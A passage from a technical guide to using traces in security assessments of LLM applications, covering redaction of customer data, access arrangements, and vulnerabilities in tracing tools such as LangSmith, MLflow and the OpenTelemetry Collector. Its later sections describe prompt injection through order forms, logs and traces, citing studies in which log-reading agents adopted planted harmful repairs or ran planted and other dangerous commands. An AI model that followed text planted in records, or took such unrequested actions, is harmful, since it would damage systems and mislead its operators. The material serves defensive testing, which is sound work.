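Hashing also protects the address less than it seems to. The same input always produces the same hash, so anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for 7c1e. An ordinary laptop could check 5,000 customers' addresses in well under a second. A hashed discount is even easier to recover, since there are only 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100. OpenTelemetry and Honeycomb's *Handle sensitive information* warn that hashes of predictable values can be reversed in practice.

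The client can add a secret key to the hash calculation so that nobody without the key can identify an address by hashing a list of guesses. The tester then has to ask the client to check a suspected address.

The client can keep the domain of the recipient's email address to show whether the recipient was external. OpenTelemetry suggests this as an alternative to hashing. With a record containing "customer.example" and a keyed hash, the tester could answer both questions. The domain would still reveal the customer's company, and a personal domain might identify the individual.

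### Redaction that hides the evidence and not the customer

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what different versions of a trace reveal. The study used 240 runs of three small data workflows with invented customers, and planted a fault in 210 of them. In 60 of the faulty runs, the workflow returned records that belonged wholly or partly to the wrong customer, which resembles the leak of d4. A diagnostic program read each version of the trace and proposed a repair. A separate program searched the same version for the identity of the customer named in the request.

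| Version of the trace | Correct output after the proposed repair (of 210) | Customer's full identifier or email address exposed (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted | 210 | 240 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 163 |
| Sensitive fields deleted | 140 | 226 |
| Presidio, an open-source redaction tool, with default settings | 184 | 235 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
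| Pseudonyms that change with each run | 210 | 0 |

Pattern-based redaction removed information needed for diagnosis and still left personal data exposed. It replaced the identifiers of the requested customer and the records' real owner with placeholders, so the diagnostic program could not detect that they differed and missed all 60 wrong-customer faults. It also left encoded copies of the customer's email address, for instance inside a notification, and the search program decoded them.

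The last two versions remove the names but keep the comparison. With a comparison fact, the client's software makes the comparison before releasing the trace and gives the result, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". With pseudonyms, the software replaces each customer's identifiers with a consistent code, and the reader makes the comparison.

Comparison facts cover only the questions that someone thought of in advance. A second, independently written diagnostic program repaired all 42 faulty runs in its test when given pseudonyms, but only 39 when given comparison facts. If the pseudonyms change with each run, however, an assessor cannot tell from them whether the same recipient appears in two traces. Keeping the same pseudonyms throughout the assessment would solve this, but it would also make a customer's traces easy to link.

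An attacker can also use numbers to identify people. One who knew how many rows of data each customer had could pick out the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, using any of the 15 versions. Removing seven count fields from the comparison-fact version stopped this attack, and the first program's repairs still worked.

The zeros in the table are less certain than the failures because Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym software for the same identifier formats that their search program looked for. A real trace could still leak identifiers in other formats. The experiment also tested only repairs of data workflows, and a security tester may need evidence that those repairs did not require.

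### Terms of access

| Arrangement | Cost in realism | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic accounts and documents | Lacks the forgotten files and tangled permissions of real data | Low if the assessor writes them |
| Separate test environment with full capture | May differ from production in its settings, data and connected services | The client builds it and may leave out a weak component |
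| Time-limited read access to production traces | Low, but covers only what happened in that period | The client chooses the period and any redaction |
| Queries that the client runs | Low, because the traces are real | High, because the assessor relies on the client's answers |

Synthetic accounts are the best starting point because capturing full traces from them exposes few real people. One model is *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a collection of agent traces for research, made using predefined tasks without personal user data and a browser with no profile, cookies or history. The traces were still filtered for file paths and possible personal identifiers, then each was inspected by hand. Assessors should expect similar leftovers, such as a developer's name in a file path.

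An assessor who uses a separate test environment needs evidence that it matches production. They can compare the model version, tool list, permission rules and guardrail settings, then repeat a few harmless requests in both environments. The assessor should also ask for a copy of the real permission structure with invented text in the documents. This would provide much of the realism that synthetic data lacks, although folder names and group memberships can themselves be sensitive.

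Read access to production traces is useful for answering questions about past events, such as whether anyone outside the test has received d4. The client can limit this access to certain fields and a few days, and log what the assessor opens. Any live credentials in those traces should be replaced afterwards. The client and assessor also need to agree on who keeps the evidence for the retest, because the trace store may delete it before then.

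When the client runs the queries, the assessor writes a question such as "Which prompts from sales accounts contained text from legal documents?" and receives a count or a list of trace identifiers. This reveals little personal data, but the client could run the query incorrectly or leave out an embarrassing result. To detect this, the assessor can watch the query run. They can also plant several violations without telling the client how many, then check that the answer includes them all. Even with these checks, the assessor may miss a failure that nobody thought to ask about but that they might have noticed while browsing the traces.

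These arrangements work best together. An assessor can use synthetic data and full capture to find flaws, then confirm them with test accounts in production and use client-run queries to learn how many real requests the flaws affected.

### Whether inside access overstates the risk

A client may object that outside attackers cannot read its traces, so a test that relies on them exaggerates the danger. This is a good reason not to use the test's success rate as a forecast. VeriGrey, the fuzzer that used traces, had almost double the black-box fuzzer's success rate against GPT-4.1, so an outsider with the same number of attempts would probably do worse. The objection also applies to leaks that stay inside the system. In many of AgentLeak's runs, someone who saw only the final output would have received none of the leaked data.

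An attacker doesn't need traces to carry out an attack that the assessor used traces to find. A customer who has never seen the prompt can make the sales assistant send the email by putting the right instruction in an order form, and will know that it worked when the message arrives. The d4 leak is different because the employee has no sign that the legal document was in the prompt. The assessor should therefore rate the leak's harm by what an employee could extract through replies.

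The assessor can measure how often each attack would work for an outsider by repeating it through the endpoint with only the permissions and feedback an outsider would have. This doesn't measure how hard the attack is to discover. To estimate that difficulty, the client can give a second tester the same goals and number of attempts, but not the traces or the first tester's results. If the second tester fails, the report should describe the flaw as harder to find, not as absent.

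Some attackers also have better information than people who raise this objection assume. If the application is built on an open-source agent, an outsider can install a copy, turn on full tracing and develop the attack there. An employee with access to the company's trace store can develop it without a copy.

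## Trace collection and storage as a target for attackers

An attacker may be able to gain access to a company's traces through a flaw in the tracing software. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers and vendors published security advisories for the trace stores LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix, Helicone and MLflow. They also published several for the OpenTelemetry Collector, which forwards traces to a store. In most of these flaws, the software trusted something an attacker could control.

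| Part of the tracing system | What it wrongly trusted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Library inside the application | Headers on incoming requests | LangSmith's library sent traces to an address given in a request |
| Path to the store | A login token that it had not properly checked | The Collector accepted data from unauthorised senders |
| Store and its web interface | Any logged-in user | MLflow let users read and edit other teams' traces |
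| People and models that read traces | Text inside the trace | Grafana could run code hidden in an error report |

### The library inside the application

LangSmith's tracing library can send copies of a trace to several addresses. Services handling the same request can pass these addresses to one another in a header named `baggage`. The library treated every such header as if it came from the application's own services, but anyone who can send a request can write one. OSV's *GHSA-v34v-rq6j-cj6p* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that an attacker could add an outside address and receive the trace, including the model's inputs and outputs.

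The attacker would probably receive only the trace of their own request, but that trace can contain text they aren't allowed to see. If the sales employee had done this, the trace would have contained the text of d4, the legal department's chunk, which the assistant's reply never quoted. The entry rates the severity as moderate and the loss of confidentiality as low, which seems too low for an application with content capture on. The fixed version of the library ignores addresses and credentials in the header. A company that cannot upgrade can remove the header from outside requests.

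A later flaw in the same library also came from trusting a tracing header. It affected TracingMiddleware, which reads these headers automatically. Docker Scout's *GHSA-f4xh-w4cj-qxq8* describes two defects that together caused the flaw. The library copied a field from the header into the trace without checking it, and that field could name a file to attach. A check meant to stop the library from opening local files tested for the wrong type of data, so it never took effect. An outsider could therefore make the server upload one of its own files to LangSmith as an attachment.

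The file went to the company's own LangSmith workspace, so the attacker also needed permission to read traces there. A contractor or an outside assessor might have that permission, and the assessor would then have had far more access than the client meant to grant.

GitLab's *GHSA-f4xh-w4cj-qxq8* (2026) gives this flaw 7.7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59152* (2026) has a draft score of 5.0. The scores differ only because GitLab rates the loss of confidentiality as high and Red Hat rates it as low. The higher rating fits any server whose files include passwords or keys. The advisories for these two header flaws mention no attacks.

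A library can also leak data that developers believe they have hidden. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langsmith package* lists a flaw in LangSmith's setting for hiding outputs. When a model streamed its answer, the library recorded each piece as a separate event, which the setting did not cover. A company could turn on the setting, see that it hid an unstreamed answer in a trace, and still store every streamed answer in full.

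The tracing library itself may be malicious. Snyk's *@mastra/arize* lists embedded malicious code in version 1.2.3 of the package, which sends traces from the agent framework Mastra to Arize. A company that installed this version would have run the code inside its application, where the package handles trace data.

### Shared prompts and agents

Two other LangSmith flaws involve its hub for sharing prompts and agents. An application can download a public prompt from the hub and load it automatically. LangSmith's library treated these prompts like the company's own, even though strangers could have written them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026) calls a prompt's contents "executable configuration" because they can change which server the application sends its model calls to. They can also read secrets from the application's environment if one optional setting is on.

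An application was exposed only if it loaded a public prompt from an untrusted or compromised account and did not check the contents. OSV's *CVE-2026-45134* lists fixes for both the Python and JavaScript libraries. Prompts from the company's own workspace carry a similar risk if an attacker steals a key that allows editing them. To check whether model calls were redirected, a tester can look at the server.address attribute of their spans, if the instrumentation records it.

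The security company Noma Security named the other flaw AgentSmith. The Hacker News reported it in June 2025 with a severity score of 8.8. An attacker could publish an agent whose settings sent all its traffic through the attacker's server. Anyone who tried the agent would reveal their prompts and uploaded files, and possibly their OpenAI key. A company that copied the agent into its own workspace would keep leaking data.

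The AgentSmith flaw involved shared agents in the prompt hub. It is a reason to check where an agent came from, but not evidence that outsiders could read LangSmith's trace store. LangChain, which makes LangSmith, learned of the flaw on 29 October 2024 and deployed a fix on 6 November. It also added a warning for users who copy an agent with a custom proxy.

### The path to the store

A flaw between the application and the store can let an attacker add false traces. One of the Collector's optional components is meant to check senders' Microsoft Azure tokens, but according to OSV's *GHSA-pjv4-3c63-699f* (2026), it did not validate them. According to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, the component requested a token for itself and compared the sender's token with that one. Anyone who had obtained such a token could reuse it to send data to the Collector.

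The flaw has a severity score of 8.1, which includes impact on integrity and availability but none on confidentiality. This means an attacker could send false data or disrupt the service but not read traces. For an assessor, a false span can be as damaging as a stolen one, because it could show a permission check that never happened.

Other Collector components have had similar problems. Wiz's *CVE-2026-55701* describes a receiver for GitHub data that ignored the authentication header its operator had configured. Fluid Attacks describes an older case in which an attacker could guess a token from small differences in response time and then feed fabricated data into the pipeline. These components are all optional, so an assessor should find out which ones the company uses before reporting an old Collector as vulnerable.

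False records can also affect an application's behaviour. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that recommends software packages based on how often they have worked. An attacker reports false failures for a secure package and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious package. The paper suggests comparing the events that clients sent with those that arrived, and checking whether most of the reported failures come from a single source. An assessor can use the same checks to look for false spans.

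### The store and its web interface

Researchers at Miggo Security found a flaw in LangSmith Studio, a web interface for developers. A link to Studio could specify which server the page contacted, and Studio did not check the address. If a logged-in user visited a malicious website, their browser could send their session token to the attacker. The token worked for five minutes, long enough to open the account and read its traces.

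Miggo reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. LangChain fixed its cloud service that month, on the 15th or the 20th (Miggo's account gives both dates), and now requires users to approve such addresses in advance. In January 2026 the company said it had found no evidence of exploitation. Miggo points out that a flaw in a hosted platform exposes every customer at once, but that the vendor can also protect them all with a single fix. Companies that run LangSmith themselves had to install the update.

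*CVE-2026-8147* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports that the open-source machine-learning platform MLflow had no permission checks on its trace interface, even with logins switched on. Any user with an account could read, change or delete traces from projects they had no right to open. A few months earlier, GitLab's *CVE-2025-15381* (2026) had described the same missing checks for reading traces and adding assessments to them.

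Trace stores often keep the API keys that companies use to access paid models, so a flaw can expose those keys as well as the traces. In Langfuse, ordinary members of a project could obtain the stored keys (OSV, *CVE-2026-41487*, 2026). In Helicone, an administrator at one customer could obtain other customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock, because Helicone decrypted the requested key without checking that it belonged to the administrator's organisation (Lutra Security, *Helicone Cross-Tenant Provider Key Disclosure via Missing Organization Filter*, 2026). Phoenix had a milder flaw that let an attacker inject code into its login and logout pages (Aikido, *arize-phoenix is vulnerable to Cross-site Scripting (XSS)*, 2025).

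Vendors' assurances that a flaw was not exploited depend on how far back they can check. Langfuse also had a flaw that exposed the member lists of other organisations. According to Akaoma's *langfuse CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*, the maintainers checked 30 days of access logs for the cloud service and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. That is good evidence for those 30 days but not for any earlier period. There is less reassurance about a separate flaw in Helicone's gateway. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15508* (2026) reports that a working exploit is public and that the vendor did not respond when told about the flaw.

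Companies that host a trace store themselves may also leave it open to the internet. The internet-scanning company Censys found more than 294,000 public addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. The reported total does not separate trace stores from other tools, and an exposed tool may still require a login, so the total is not an estimate of how many trace stores are open. The finding is still a reason to check a client's store from outside the company network.

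### Hostile text in a person's browser

A trace contains text that outsiders wrote, such as questions, file names and web addresses. If the trace viewer inserts this text into a page without making it safe, the reader's browser may run it as code, which is called stored cross-site scripting.

Grafana (2026) disclosed such a flaw in its trace view, which could treat a stack trace (the list of functions running when an error occurred) as part of the web page. The flaw appeared to affect only data sources that use one of the interfaces of Jaeger, an open-source trace store. OSV's *GHSA-2w8w-qhg4-f78j* (2023) describes the same flaw in how Jaeger's own trace view handled span attributes. MLflow had a related flaw involving uploaded model files. According to CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-33865* (2026), code in such a file could take over the session of a user who viewed it or act on that user's behalf.

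Assessors are more exposed than most users because they deliberately open traces of suspected attacks. They should use a separate browser profile and an account that can only read traces, so that a successful attacker gains as little as possible.

### Hostile text in a model's prompt

Many companies also use models to read traces and logs, to summarise or fix problems. These models are open to prompt injection through the records. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore assumes that attackers write part of the log and treats the log as untrusted input, like a retrieved document.

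Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested agents that diagnose faults in three simulated web applications. An attacker with no inside access sent requests that caused errors, knowing that applications often record the faulty input. The input contained a plausible but false explanation of the error and a harmful repair, such as reverting a program to an old version with known security flaws.

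In 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents adopted the harmful repair 90% of the time. In a separate test on one of the applications, ordinary prompt injections never worked. The false explanations probably worked better because they looked like the answer the agents were searching for.

An attack can succeed even when the attacker controls little of a trace. In the hotel-booking application, the attacker could influence only the web addresses recorded in traces. The attack still worked in 82% of trials, according to the paper, although its count of 13 failures would make the rate 78% of 60 trials.

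*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on cloud logs that contained planted commands. The rate at which models ran the planted command ranged from 0% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, Llama's rate fell to 30% and no other model exceeded 2%.

Detecting an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet 4.6 detected the injection in 71.9% of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it ran other commands that Shah classed as dangerous. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when it was not inside a log.

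These models are well behind current ones, which may resist more often. Pasquini and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than GPT-4o. *LogJack* tested logs rather than traces, and its agents could request any command. Shah notes that agents in production may have more limited tools.

Pasquini and colleagues propose removing outsiders' text before the agent reads it. Before deployment, the defender sends a unique marker through every input they can find, then searches the records for it. Outsiders can influence any field that contains the marker. The defence later replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12", using the same label whenever the same value appears. With this defence on, none of the attacks worked.

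This defence suits an agent that repairs servers, which rarely needs the exact words a user typed, but in a security review those words may be the evidence. If the defence replaced the customer's order form with a label, a model checking the sales assistant's trace could not find a prompt injection in the form.

A security review is safer if the model can read the original text but has no tools that can change anything. Shah notes that an agent limited to reading cannot run an attacker's commands, whatever the log contains. The model could still write a false summary, for instance if the planted text claims that an administrator approved the email. The assessor should therefore check the original spans before accepting a model's conclusion that a trace is clean.

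Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing identifiers, hashes and pointers instead of full content, mainly to save space. This would also keep hostile text away from models that need only timings and tool names.

### Testing the tracing system

An assessor can start by comparing the client's software with the versions below. Severity scores are only a rough guide to priority. The flaw in Helicone's gateway, for example, scores 6.3 under version 3 of CVSS and 2.1 under version 4.

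| Software and flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith library: redirected traces | Python from 0.4.10; JavaScript from 0.3.41 | Python 0.6.3; JavaScript 0.4.6 | Moderate |
| LangSmith library: file upload | All earlier Python versions | Python 0.8.18 | 7.7 |
| LangSmith library: public prompts | All earlier versions | Python 0.8.0; JavaScript 0.6.0 | 7.1 |
| LangSmith, self-hosted: account takeover | Earlier versions | 0.12.71 | No score from Miggo |
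| Collector: Azure tokens | 0.124.0 to 0.150.0 | Use a version after 0.150.0 | 8.1 |
| Collector: GitHub receiver | Up to 0.150.0 | Use a version after 0.150.0 | 6.9 |
| MLflow: trace permissions | All earlier versions | 3.14.0 | 8.1 |
| Langfuse: model keys | From 3.68.0 | 3.167.0 | 5.3 |
| Helicone: model keys | All earlier revisions | Code revision ca34549 | 8.3 |
| Phoenix: login pages | 10.0.0 to 12.2.0 | 12.3.0 | Medium |
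| Grafana: trace view | Earlier 12.2 and 12.3 releases | 12.2.4+security-01; 12.3.2+security-01 | 6.8 |

Version checks find only known flaws, and a fully updated system can still have unsafe settings. With the client's permission, the assessor can test the same trust assumptions directly, using invented data:

- **Incoming headers:** Check whether tracing headers from outside reach the application, and whether it sends trace data anywhere except the approved address.
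- **The Collector:** Try to submit a labelled test span without a credential, then with one meant for another service. If the span reaches the store, an attacker could add false evidence the same way.
- **Permissions:** Use two accounts from different projects. Each should fail to read, edit or delete the other's test traces, both on the website and through the programming interface, where MLflow's checks were missing. Find out which roles can see stored model keys.
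- **Redaction:** Have the assistant repeat an invented secret, with streaming on and then off. Search the whole store for it, including events and attachments.
- **Display:** Put a harmless formatting tag, such as the one for bold text, in a question and in a file name. If the viewer shows bold text instead of the tag, it may also run code.
- **Models that read traces:** Plant a request to include an invented word in the summary. If the word appears as an instruction the model followed, find out which tools that model can use.

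Pasquini and colleagues' marker method can show which fields are worth trying. After the assessment, the client should delete or isolate the planted text. Otherwise, a model that analyses the traces months later could follow the tester's instructions.

### Whether the evidence is worth the exposure

An assessment adds little new risk for a company that already traces its application, because the tracing library, the trace store and their flaws are already present. The main additions are the assessor's account and any content capture switched on for the test accounts.

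For a company with no tracing, however, a separate test environment is the better choice. Tracing in production would mean adding code that runs on every request and building a store that attracts attackers, perhaps for a test that lasts two weeks. In a test environment, someone who exploited a flaw like the one in LangSmith's headers would get only the trace of an invented contract.

Turning off content capture reduces the damage but does not remove it. The middleware flaw exposed files on the server, and the Langfuse and Helicone flaws exposed model keys. None of these flaws depended on recorded prompts. Without content capture, the company also would not have had the recorded prompt that proved the d4 leak. Underhill (2026), in *Hack the AI Brain*, recommends removing sensitive data before it reaches the store and limiting who can open the store.

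For most applications that handle confidential documents or can act on other systems, the evidence is worth the added exposure, as long as the company keeps the software up to date and restricts access. An assessor who finds that ordinary users can edit traces should report that flaw first. Until the company fixes it, the assessor should check important findings against a record those users cannot change, such as the mail service's log.
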